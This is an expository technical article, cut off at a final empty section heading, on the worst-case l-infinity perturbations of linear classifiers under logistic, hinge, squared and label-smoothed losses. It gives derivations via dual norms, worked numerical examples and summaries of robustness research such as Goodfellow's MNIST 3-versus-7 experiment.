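# Worst-case l-infinity perturbations of linear classifiers under cross-entropy and hinge loss

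## Linear classifiers, margins and the two losses

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credit the discovery to earlier experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, in which neural networks mislabelled images that a person could not distinguish from correctly labelled ones. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause such errors when the input has many features, because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. Earlier explanations had relied on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

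That argument makes the linear classifier a natural place to study the problem. It is also practical to study, because an exact formula gives the adversary's best perturbation, whereas a neural network requires a numerical search. Linear models also remain in wide use. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, point to genetics and computational biology, where features can far outnumber observations and researchers often prefer simple, heavily regularised models.

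The damage an adversary can do during training depends on how large a change it may make and on the loss function, which turns a prediction into a penalty. Linear classifiers are commonly trained with cross-entropy, which gives logistic regression, or hinge loss, which gives the support vector machine.

### Scores, margins and norms

A linear classifier consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each input feature, and a single number b, the bias. For an input x with d features it computes the score

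w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The true label y is likewise +1 or −1. Multiplying the score by the label gives the margin:

m = y(w·x + b).

The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. For example, let w = (2, −1, 2), b = −1 and x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5). The score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 1.0 − 1 = 1, so the margin is 1 if the true label is +1 and −1 if the true label is −1.

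Norms measure the size of a vector, and three of them matter for what follows. The l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The l2 norm ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The l-infinity norm ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries. For w = (2, −1, 2) they are

- ‖w‖₁ = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5
- ‖w‖₂ = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3
- ‖w‖∞ = 2

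The scale of a margin is arbitrary, because doubling both w and b doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Dividing the margin by ‖w‖₂ removes the dependence on scale and gives the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary, which is 1/3 in the example. In work on support vector machines, "margin" can also mean the width of the strip between the two classes, 2/‖w‖₂, which is a property of the classifier rather than of a single example.

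### Logistic loss and hinge loss

The obvious way to train a classifier would be to minimise the number of mistakes. That count jumps from one whole number to another as the weights change, and Wang and Scott (2023), in *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification*, note that minimising it directly is often intractable. Training therefore uses a continuous function of the margin as a stand-in. The logistic loss is

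log(1 + exp(−m)),

with the natural logarithm, and the hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − m).

The logistic and hinge losses depend on the example only through its margin m. The slope of each loss in m determines how much a small drop in the margin increases the loss. The logistic loss has slope −1/(1 + exp(m)), which lies strictly between −1 and 0 at every margin. The hinge loss has slope −1 below m = 1 and slope 0 above it.

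| Margin m | Logistic loss | Slope of logistic loss | Hinge loss | Slope of hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | −0.881 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.500 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0 | none (corner) |
| 3 | 0.049 | −0.047 | 0 | 0 |

For badly misclassified examples, both losses grow by about one unit for every unit the margin falls. At m = 3, the hinge loss is zero and stays zero under a small change in the margin, while the logistic loss is small but still positive and keeps falling as the margin grows. At m = 1, the hinge loss has a corner, where an optimisation algorithm can use any number from −1 to 0 as the slope (called a subgradient).

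The threshold of 1 in the hinge loss comes from the way Vapnik and others set up the support vector machine. In the form that Santosa (2005), in *Learning from Data with Uncertainty*, gives, the machine minimises

½‖w‖₂² + C·(t₁ + … + t_n), subject to m_i + t_i ≥ 1 and t_i ≥ 0 for every training example i.

Each t_i is a slack variable, the amount by which example i may fall short of a margin of 1, and the constant C sets how heavily the objective penalizes this slack. The smallest slack that satisfies both constraints is t_i = max(0, 1 − m_i), which is the hinge loss. The squared norm penalizes large weights and is not part of the hinge loss.

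### Cross-entropy with two outputs

The logistic loss is often called cross-entropy, and in software it often looks different. Neural-network libraries typically use one score per class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Cross-entropy is then minus the logarithm of the true class's probability.

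With two classes, let the scores be s₊ = w₊·x + b₊ for class +1 and s₋ = w₋·x + b₋ for class −1. The softmax probability of class +1 is

exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋))),

where the right-hand side comes from dividing top and bottom by exp(s₊). If the true class is +1, the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋))). If the true class is −1, the same steps give log(1 + exp(s₊ − s₋)). One formula covers both cases:

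log(1 + exp(−y(s₊ − s₋))).

This is the logistic loss of a single linear classifier with weights w = w₊ − w₋ and bias b = b₊ − b₋. For example, scores of 1.7 and 0.7 give the true class +1 a probability of 0.731 and a cross-entropy of 0.313, the table's value for a margin of 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes one of the two outputs as redundant.

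The equivalence extends to training. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the two-output cross-entropy is equivalent to gradient descent on the logistic loss. The gradients for the two weight vectors sum to zero, so w₊ + w₋ stays constant, and the difference w₊ − w₋ follows the path of ordinary logistic regression with twice the step size. So for two classes, anything true of the logistic loss also holds for cross-entropy. With three or more classes, there are several score differences, so the loss no longer reduces to a function of a single margin.

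### The l-infinity ball

An adversary who could change an input without limit could turn any example into any other, so the problem needs a limit on the perturbation δ, the vector that the adversary adds to x. The l-infinity ball of radius ε is the set of all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no feature changes by more than ε. The ball is shaped like a box, which is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three, because the adversary can change each feature by up to ε regardless of how much it changes the others.

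A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. An l2 budget of 0.25 lets the adversary change one pixel by 0.25, or all of them by about 0.009 each. An l-infinity budget of 0.25 lets the adversary change every pixel by 0.25, which gives a perturbation with l2 norm 0.25 × √784 = 7.

Goodfellow and colleagues justify the box by the limited precision of measurements. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If two inputs differ by less than that in every pixel, a camera or file format could have erased the difference, and we would expect a classifier for well-separated classes to assign both inputs to the same class. The argument applies to each feature separately, so it limits the largest change rather than the total.

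The precision argument supports only very small values of ε. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on pixels between 0 and 1, far above the storage precision. They justified this value by noting that each pixel in those images essentially records "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digits easily after such a change. A suitable ε therefore depends on the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the l-infinity ball as a stand-in for visual similarity and acknowledged that fuller notions of similarity remained to be worked out. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, describe l-infinity attacks as the most used in practice but less well understood in theory than attacks under other norms.

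### Boxes around noisy data

About a decade before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, researchers in optimisation had put boxes around training data to account for measurement error. El Ghaoui (2002) reinterpreted the support vector machine in these terms in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, a set of slides for an October workshop. If each data point lies somewhere inside a sphere around its recorded position, the linear classifier that separates the two classes of spheres at the largest possible radius is the ordinary support vector machine, which minimises ‖w‖₂ while keeping every margin at 1 or more. El Ghaoui then replaced the spheres with hypercubes. In the simplest case, the constraints on the margins stay the same and the quantity to minimise becomes ‖w‖₁, so the task becomes a linear programme, which standard solvers handle well.

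Hard constraints of this kind have no solution when the boxes of the two classes cannot be separated. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis dealt with overlapping data in a 2003 Berkeley technical report, "Robust Classification with Interval Data". According to Santosa, they gave every feature of every data point its own interval, with a half-width proportional to the uncertainty of that measurement, and scaled all the intervals by a single number ρ. They then chose the classifier that minimises the worst-case loss over all data sets compatible with the intervals. They did this for the hinge and logistic losses, and for a third classifier built from the class means and covariances. When all the half-widths are equal, the intervals form the l-infinity ball around each point, so the same mathematics applies to adversarial perturbations and measurement noise.

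### The robust objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training examples. Robust training first replaces each example's loss by the largest value that the loss takes anywhere in the ball around that example. With ℓ standing for either the logistic or the hinge loss, the robust objective is

(1/n) · Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ( y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b) ),

and training looks for the w and b that make it smallest. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use this form (without the bias) for logistic, exponential and hinge loss. Every example has its own perturbation δ_i, and its label y_i stays fixed. The maximum sits inside the average, so the adversary responds to weights that are already on the table. A change in w can change the best δ_i for every example.

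Mądry and colleagues trace robust optimisation problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald. They treat the inner maximum as the attacker's problem and the outer minimum as the trainer's. If the objective is low, no permitted perturbation of the training data can make the loss high, because the objective already includes each example's maximum loss. Both problems are hard to solve exactly for a neural network. For a linear classifier with either loss, the robust objective is convex in w and b, so every local minimum is global.

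Averaging over random noise in the ball would be a much weaker requirement. Noise with mean zero leaves the score unchanged on average, because some of its entries raise the score and others lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on maxout neural networks, using images of handwritten digits. A network trained on unmodified images misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random changes of ±ε in every pixel reduced the error rate to 86.2%, and training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

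In the earlier example, w = (2, −1, 2), the label is +1 and the margin is 1. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the adversary lowers every feature by 0.1. The score changes by −0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3, so the margin falls to 0.7. The logistic loss rises from 0.313 to 0.403 and the hinge loss from 0 to 0.3. This δ is in the ball, but it does not attain the inner maximum, because the middle feature has a negative weight and lowering it raised the score.

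For each loss, we first find the δ in the ball that maximises the loss, then the weights that minimise the average of those maxima. A vector of signs multiplied by ε maximises both the logistic and the hinge loss, because neither loss increases as the margin grows. The weights that minimise the two robust objectives can still differ, because the same drop in margin raises the two losses by different amounts.

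## The perturbation that lowers a linear score most

Adding δ to the input changes the margin from m = y(w·x + b) to

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = m + y·(w·δ).

The adversary can lower the margin only through the term y·(w·δ). The bias b and the input x appear only in m, so they don't affect which δ is best. Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, likewise combines w·x + b into a single constant before solving for δ.

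### One feature at a time

Written out in full, the term is a sum with one part per feature:

y·(w·δ) = y·w₁δ₁ + y·w₂δ₂ + … + y·w_dδ_d.

The l-infinity ball limits each δ_j separately, so the adversary can minimise each term y·w_jδ_j separately. Since δ_j lies between −ε and ε, this term lies between −ε|w_j| and ε|w_j|. It is lowest when δ_j has size ε and the opposite sign to y·w_j, which gives δ_j = −ε·y·sign(w_j), where sign is +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero.

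This choice gives every part its smallest possible value at the same time, so no other δ in the ball can produce a smaller sum. Adding up the parts gives

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y·(w·δ) = −ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = −ε‖w‖₁, reached at δ = −ε·y·sign(w).

The margin drop is r = ε‖w‖₁, and the robust margin, m − r, is the smallest margin in the ball. If the robust margin is positive, the classifier labels every point in the ball correctly.

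Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (1, −0.5, 1), b = 0 and y = +1. The margin is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 and ‖w‖₁ = 3.5. The adversary lowers the first and third features and raises the second, which has a negative weight.

| ε | Perturbed input x + δ | Margin drop | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.3) | 2.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 3.5 | −0.5 |

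At ε = 1 the adversary can make the classifier get this example wrong. The robust margin reaches zero at ε = m/‖w‖₁ = 3/3.5, or about 0.86, which is the l-infinity distance from x to the decision boundary. The corresponding Euclidean distance is m/‖w‖₂.

The worst-case δ does not depend on x, so it is the same for all examples with the same label. It is −ε·sign(w) for class +1 and +ε·sign(w) for class −1. An adversary who knows the weights therefore needs to compute only one vector. Whether the drop is enough to change the prediction depends on the example's margin.

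### Hölder's inequality and the dual norm

The same result follows from a general inequality that also covers other kinds of ball. For p ≥ 1, the lp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of |entry|^p, and the l-infinity norm is its limit as p grows. Hölder's inequality states that

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Setting p = ∞ gives q = 1, so |w·δ| ≤ ε‖w‖₁ for every δ in the l-infinity ball. The margin therefore cannot fall by more than ε‖w‖₁. A complete proof must also give a δ that achieves this bound, and the sign vector does. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the dual norm to show that the bound is achieved for every pair p and q.

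The dual norm of a given norm measures how large a dot product with w can get when the other vector has size at most 1:

‖w‖_* = max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of w·u.

For any norm, scaling u by ε and using the symmetry of the ball shows that the minimum of y·(w·δ) is −ε‖w‖_*. The l-infinity and l1 norms are dual to each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual. Some papers therefore do the whole calculation in one line, as *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) does for the l-infinity ball.

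Dual norms also help when the adversary faces two limits. Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties*, study errors in travel surveys, where assuming that every answer is wrong by the maximum amount may be too pessimistic. One of their remedies adds a cap B on the total change, ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, to the limit ε on each feature. The margin drop is then the smallest value of ε‖u‖₁ + B‖v‖∞ over all ways of splitting w into u + v. In the three-feature example with ε = 0.5 and B = 1, the adversary changes the two features with the largest weights by the full 0.5 each. The drop is 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5, compared with 1.75 without the cap.

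### The l2 ball

Under an l2 limit, the features compete for a shared budget, and the adversary does best by spending more on features with larger weights. Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, from which Chan derives the solution. With the label included, it is

δ = −ε·y·w/‖w‖₂, with a margin drop of ε‖w‖₂.

This δ is proportional to w, while the l-infinity solution keeps only the signs of w. For w = (2, −1, 0.5), ‖w‖₂ is about 2.29, so an l2 budget of 0.5 gives δ = (−0.44, 0.22, −0.11) and lowers the margin by 1.15. The sign perturbation with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin by 1.75, but its Euclidean length is 0.87. A perturbation of that length along w would lower the margin by 1.98, but it would change the first feature by 0.76, which exceeds the l-infinity limit of 0.5.

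A fair comparison between norms therefore has to use a different radius for each norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) scales the radii so that the typical change per pixel stays the same, which makes the l2 radius √d times the l-infinity radius. If the weights are of similar size, the margin drop then grows with dimension at the same rate under every lp norm.

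### Zero weights and limited ranges

If w_j = 0, feature j has no effect on the score, so the adversary can set δ_j to anything between −ε and ε. The sign vector is then one of infinitely many worst-case perturbations. If no weight is zero, it is the only worst-case perturbation.

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives the worst-case perturbation for any norm as −ε·y·v/‖v‖, where v is a subgradient of the dual norm at w. For the l-infinity norm, the dual is the l1 norm, whose subgradient has the entry sign(w_j) wherever w_j is nonzero and can have any entry from −1 to 1 wherever w_j is zero. Numerical software has to pick one value. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) notes that NumPy and TensorFlow return 0 for the sign of 0, so a sign attack in either package does not change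 features with zero weight.

Many inputs also have a fixed range. A pixel scaled to lie between 0 and 1 cannot go below 0, so if it starts at 0.2 the adversary can lower it by at most 0.2, even when ε is 0.5. Let room_j be the distance from x_j to the end of the range in the harmful direction: x_j if y·w_j is positive, and 1 − x_j if y·w_j is negative. The best change to feature j has size min(ε, room_j), and the margin drop becomes

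|w₁|·min(ε, room₁) + … + |w_d|·min(ε, room_d).

The adversary can compute x + δ with the sign formula and then clip each coordinate to [0, 1]. For example, suppose w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, y = +1 and ε = 0.5 as before, and x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), which has margin 1.1. The sign formula gives (0.4, 1.3, −0.3), which clips to (0.4, 1, 0). The margin drops by 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.3, so the robust margin is −0.2. Without the range limit, it would be −0.65.

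Clipping gives the exact optimum here because the l-infinity constraint limits each feature separately. An l2 ball limits the features jointly, so clipping the unrestricted solution can leave room to change other features more. The range limit also makes the drop in score depend on x, because a black pixel contributes nothing if lowering the score would require darkening it. The formula r = ε‖w‖₁ is then only an upper bound on the drop.

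### Growth with the number of features

Adding features adds terms to ‖w‖₁ but does not change the l-infinity limit ε. If the average absolute weight is a and there are d features, then ‖w‖₁ = a·d and the margin drops by ε·a·d, which grows in proportion to d. Goodfellow and colleagues base their argument that tiny changes add up on this growth. With ε = 0.01 and a = 0.1, the drop is 0.01 for 10 features and 10 for 10,000.

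The terms add up because the adversary chooses every sign. The effects of random +ε or −ε changes mostly cancel, typically moving the score by about ε‖w‖₂. The worst case is larger by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is 1 when only one weight is nonzero, and its maximum is √d, when all weights have the same magnitude. For an image of 784 pixels, the maximum is 28.

The margin drop grows in proportion to d only if the average absolute weight stays the same as features are added. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that weights usually shrink. Neural-network training normally starts from random weights with variance 1/d, so that the output's size does not depend on the number of inputs. The average absolute weight is then proportional to 1/√d, and the margin drop grows like ε√d.

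In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised the more basic objection that the score also grows with the number of features. They argued that the ratio of the drop to the score stays constant if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. To test this, they trained linear support vector machines to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then at 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test images took l2 perturbations of length 4.6 at the lower resolution and 31 at the higher, or about 0.16 per pixel in both.

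They also constructed a problem with 10,000 pixels in which small perturbations don't change the predicted class. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. With exactly equal weights and a boundary halfway between the classes, m/‖w‖₁ is 0.5. The adversary has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach the boundary, however many pixels the image has.

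*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reports a result that seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin until weight decay is added. The experiment used a linear model trained with cross-entropy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the images enlarged by copying pixels. At ε = 0.1, the sign attack reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 53.9% on images 28 pixels wide. Accuracy under attack was a third of that 53.9% on images 56 pixels wide and a tenth of it on images 84 pixels wide, although accuracy on unperturbed images hardly changed. Adding l2 weight decay, a penalty on large weights, with its strength tuned for each image size restored accuracy under attack to 96–100% of its value on the 28-pixel images.

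The effect of copying pixels on the weights reconciles these results. If every pixel is replaced by four identical copies, dividing the original weight equally among them leaves the score and ‖w‖₁ unchanged, so a classifier for the larger images can be exactly as robust as the original. Training may not find that classifier, because gradient descent gives identical copies identical updates, so any random differences between their starting weights persist. Those differences cancel in the score of an unmodified image but add to ‖w‖₁. Weight decay shrinks them, which probably explains much of the recovery. The outcome depends on the ratio m/‖w‖₁ that training produces, even though high dimension gives the adversary more terms to add up.

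### Threes against sevens

In a well-known early demonstration of the sign formula, Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to distinguish the 3s from the 7s in MNIST. The sign perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This perturbation lowers every margin by 0.25‖w‖₁, the most that any perturbation in the ball can, so 99% of the images had an original margin no greater than 0.25‖w‖₁.

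Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the pattern of signs did not look related to 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagreed, pointing out that the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. Galloway and colleagues attributed part of the confusion to the sign function. Near the border of the image, the weights are close to but not exactly zero, so the attack changes those pixels by the full ε with almost no effect on the score.

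Galloway and colleagues also repeated the test with a more robust classifier, which they trained with l2 weight decay, starting from the average 3 minus the average 7. The sign attack's error rate fell from 99% to 59%, while error on unmodified images rose from 1.6% to 4%. They also tried a perturbation proportional to the weights, scaled up by a large factor and clipped at ±ε, so that the pixels with the smallest weights changed by less than ε. It caused 58.9% error, compared with 59.1% for the sign attack, and reduced the average l2 distortion from 4.57% to 4.00%.

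The paper by Goodfellow and colleagues gives the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the input as −sign(w), but Galloway and colleagues pointed out that it should be −y·sign(w). The two expressions agree only when y = +1. For an example of class −1, adding −ε·sign(w) raises the margin by ε‖w‖₁, making the example easier to classify. The printed training objective has the same error, with y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b) where it should have ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b). The experiment must have used the correct signs, because otherwise the attack would have made one of the two digits easier to classify and the error rate could not have come near 99%.

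## Why a loss that falls with the margin fixes the direction

The perturbation δ = −ε·y·sign(w), which lowers the margin by the full r = ε‖w‖₁, also maximises the loss if three conditions hold:

1. The loss depends on the input only through the margin m, so we can write it as ℓ(m).
2. ℓ(m) never rises as m rises.
3. Inside the ball, the margin can take every value from m − r to m + r and no others.

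A linear classifier always satisfies the condition on the range of the margin, because the adversary can reach any value between the two extremes by scaling the sign vector: δ = −t·ε·y·sign(w), with t between −1 and 1, gives the margin m − t·r. Choosing d separate changes therefore reduces to choosing one number, the point between m − r and m + r where ℓ is largest. If ℓ never rises with the margin, that point is the left end, so

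max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = ℓ(m − r).

The worst-case logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m + r)), and the worst-case hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m + r). *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) derives both formulas from monotonicity and applies them to the linear last layer of a neural network, with an adversary who perturbs that layer's inputs rather than the pixels. The formulas replace the single step of gradient ascent that an earlier method used to approximate the maximum.

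### Convexity is not needed

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give the closed-form worst case for losses that are convex and decreasing, but the argument above requires only that the loss never increases with the margin. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use convexity to prove that a convex loss of a linear score attains its maximum at one of the two ends of the interval, and then use monotonicity to determine which end. Without either property, the loss could peak inside the interval, and a shorter multiple of the sign vector would be the worst case.

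Several non-convex losses satisfy all three conditions. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(m), which levels off for badly misclassified examples. The 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, is 1 when m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − m/ρ)), is a rescaled hinge loss capped at 1.

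The table shows these losses for the earlier example with w = (2, −1, 0.5), m = 3 and ε = 1, where r = 3.5. The perturbation δ = (−1, 1, −1) maximizes the loss in every row.

| Loss | Convex? | Value at m = 3 | Worst-case value, at m − r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes | 0.049 | 0.974 |
| Hinge | yes | 0 | 1.5 |
| Exponential, exp(−m) | yes | 0.050 | 1.649 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.005 | 1.462 |
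| ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 0–1 | no | 0 | 1 |

Where a loss is flat, as the hinge loss is above m = 1, other perturbations may give the same loss as the one that minimizes the margin, but none gives a higher loss.

Calibration theory gives a reason to consider non-convex losses in robust training. A surrogate loss is calibrated if, roughly, nearly minimizing its expected value at an input also nearly minimizes the expected robust 0–1 loss there. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) rules out calibration for worst-case versions of convex losses and proves it for the worst-case ρ-margin loss, including when the classifier is linear. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) goes further, bounding the excess robust error of a linear classifier by its excess worst-case ρ-margin loss. Training is harder with this loss because the robust objective is no longer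 convex in the weights, but the adversary's problem is no harder.

### Computing robust accuracy exactly

The 0–1 loss has the same worst-case perturbation as the training losses, so testing that perturbation is enough to measure robust accuracy, the share of examples that stay correctly classified everywhere in their balls. An example is robustly correct exactly when m > ε‖w‖₁. Given the weights, one can compute the margins once and get the robust accuracy for every ε without running an attack. The calculation is the same whether the weights came from logistic regression, a support vector machine or another method.

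Bao and colleagues make the same observation for an l2 adversary in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020). If the weights have Euclidean length 1, the robust 0–1 loss is an ordinary 0–1 loss with its threshold moved from zero to the radius of the ball. Likewise, for the l-infinity ball, scaling the weights so that ‖w‖₁ = 1 puts the threshold at ε.

When the distribution of the data is known, the formula also gives the robust accuracy on new examples. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, work this out for independent features, where feature j has a normal distribution with mean y·μ_j and standard deviation σ_j. With no bias, the margin is normal too, with mean w·μ and variance w₁²σ₁² + … + w_d²σ_d². The robust accuracy is therefore

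Ψ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / √(w₁²σ₁² + … + w_d²σ_d²) ),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The weights that maximise it are proportional to

sign(μ_j) · max(0, |μ_j| − ε) / σ_j².

A feature gets zero weight if its mean is no larger than ε in absolute value, because the adversary can cancel the label's entire effect on it. Take two features with means (1, 0.2) and standard deviations (1, 0.2). Without an adversary, the best weights are (1, 5), which give 92.1% accuracy. With ε = 0.2, their robust accuracy is 71.4%. The weights (1, 0), which ignore the second feature, have a lower ordinary accuracy of 84.1% but a higher robust accuracy of 78.8%.

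### Squared loss

Some classifiers are trained by least squares on labels y = ±1. With score s = w·x + b and margin m = ys, the loss is (y − s)², which equals (1 − m)² because y² = 1. This loss falls as m increases to 1 and then rises, so it penalises correctly classified examples whose margin is larger than 1.

This loss still depends on the input only through m, and it is convex, so the maximum is at one of the two ends. The adversary picks the end farther from 1, which gives

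max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of the squared loss = (|1 − m| + r)².

For m below 1, the adversary lowers the margin as before. For m above 1, the worst-case perturbation is +ε·y·sign(w), which raises it. At m = 1, the two perturbations give the same loss.

Suppose the margin m is 1.5 and a perturbation can change it by at most r = 1.75. The squared loss is 1.56 at the lowest reachable margin, −0.25, and 5.06 at the highest, 3.25. An adversary who maximises squared loss therefore moves the example farther from the decision boundary, even though another perturbation in the same ball would cause the classifier to misclassify it. An evaluation that generated its attacks from squared loss would count this example as robust.

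Ribeiro and colleagues derive the formula for regression, where it makes more sense because predictions can miss a numerical target on either side and the adversary makes the existing error larger. In classification, training on the worst-case squared loss still gives some protection. If |1 − m| + r is less than 1, then m − r is positive, so a worst-case squared loss below 1 guarantees that the example is robustly correct. However, the objective also penalises large margins, which are harmless. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², avoids this because it is zero above m = 1, and its worst-case perturbation is again −ε·y·sign(w).

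### Cross-entropy with label smoothing

Label smoothing, a common modification of cross-entropy, also makes the loss non-monotonic in the margin. Ordinary cross-entropy has a target probability of 1 for the true class, and label smoothing mixes that target with a uniform distribution over the classes. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) describes a version with mixing weight α, so with two classes the targets are 1 − α/2 for the true class and α/2 for the other. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives α = 0.1 as the typical setting.

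The classifier gives the true class the probability 1/(1 + exp(−m)), so the smoothed loss is

(1 − α/2)·log(1 + exp(−m)) + (α/2)·log(1 + exp(m)).

Since log(1 + exp(m)) = m + log(1 + exp(−m)), this simplifies to

log(1 + exp(−m)) + αm/2.

Label smoothing adds a linear penalty on the margin m. The slope of the loss with respect to m is then −1/(1 + exp(m)) + α/2, which is zero at m = log((2 − α)/α), or about 2.94 for α = 0.1. Above that margin the loss rises. Müller and colleagues describe the same effect in neural networks, where smoothing pushes the gap between the correct class's score and the others toward a constant that depends on α.

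Goibert and Dohmatob generalize the simplification by proving that any label-smoothing scheme adds a linear penalty on the scores. Their standard scheme moves all of α to the wrong classes, so with two classes the penalty is αm rather than αm/2. The minimum for α = 0.1 is then at about 2.20, and values of α from different papers are not directly comparable.

If the margin is at most 2.94, the adversary should lower it at any radius. Above 2.94, the best direction depends on the radius. The following values are for m = 4 and α = 0.1, where the unperturbed loss is 0.218.

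| Margin drop r | Loss at m − r | Loss at m + r | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.236 | raise the margin |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.351 | lower the margin |
| 5 | 1.263 | 0.450 | lower the margin |

The worst-case direction switches from raising the margin to lowering it at r ≈ 2.92. A small decrease in the margin brings the loss closer to its minimum, but a large one moves the margin past the minimum, where the loss rises much more steeply. To the right of the minimum, the slope never exceeds α/2 = 0.05, so raising the margin by r adds less than 0.05r to the loss.

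Even if the increase is small, it affects attacks that follow the gradient, because they use the sign of the slope. At m = 4 the smoothed loss has a positive slope, so a full step along its gradient with r = 5 raises the margin to 9. The opposite step would have lowered it to −1 and caused an error. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains the effect of smoothing on gradient attacks with a toy model in which the correct class's score falls along the search direction. For a linear classifier, that holds only when the margin is below the value that minimizes the smoothed loss. An attack on the unsmoothed loss, or directly on the margin, avoids the problem.

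This makes it harder to judge whether label smoothing is a defence. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) proposes it as a way to imitate adversarial training with less computation, on the grounds that both produce small gaps between the scores. In a linear classifier, small gaps are not enough for robustness. Halving w and b halves every margin but also halves ε‖w‖₁, so exactly the same examples remain robustly correct. Smoothing can improve robust accuracy only if it changes the sizes of the weights and bias relative to one another.

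An experiment by Goibert and Dohmatob suggests that adversarial label smoothing can move a linear classifier's weights toward the most robust direction. They used normally distributed features with μ_j = σ_j². For these features, the most accurate classifier without an adversary weights every feature equally, while the most robust classifier gives more weight to features with larger means. Their smoothing method, which moves label probability α to the class with the lowest score, shifted weight toward those features. With both 10 and 100 features, the resulting classifiers were more accurate under attack than the equal-weight classifier, especially for small α. The experiment covers only one family of distributions, but the robust accuracy of a linear classifier has an exact formula, so the result doesn't rely on an attack that might be too weak.

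### The TRADES penalty

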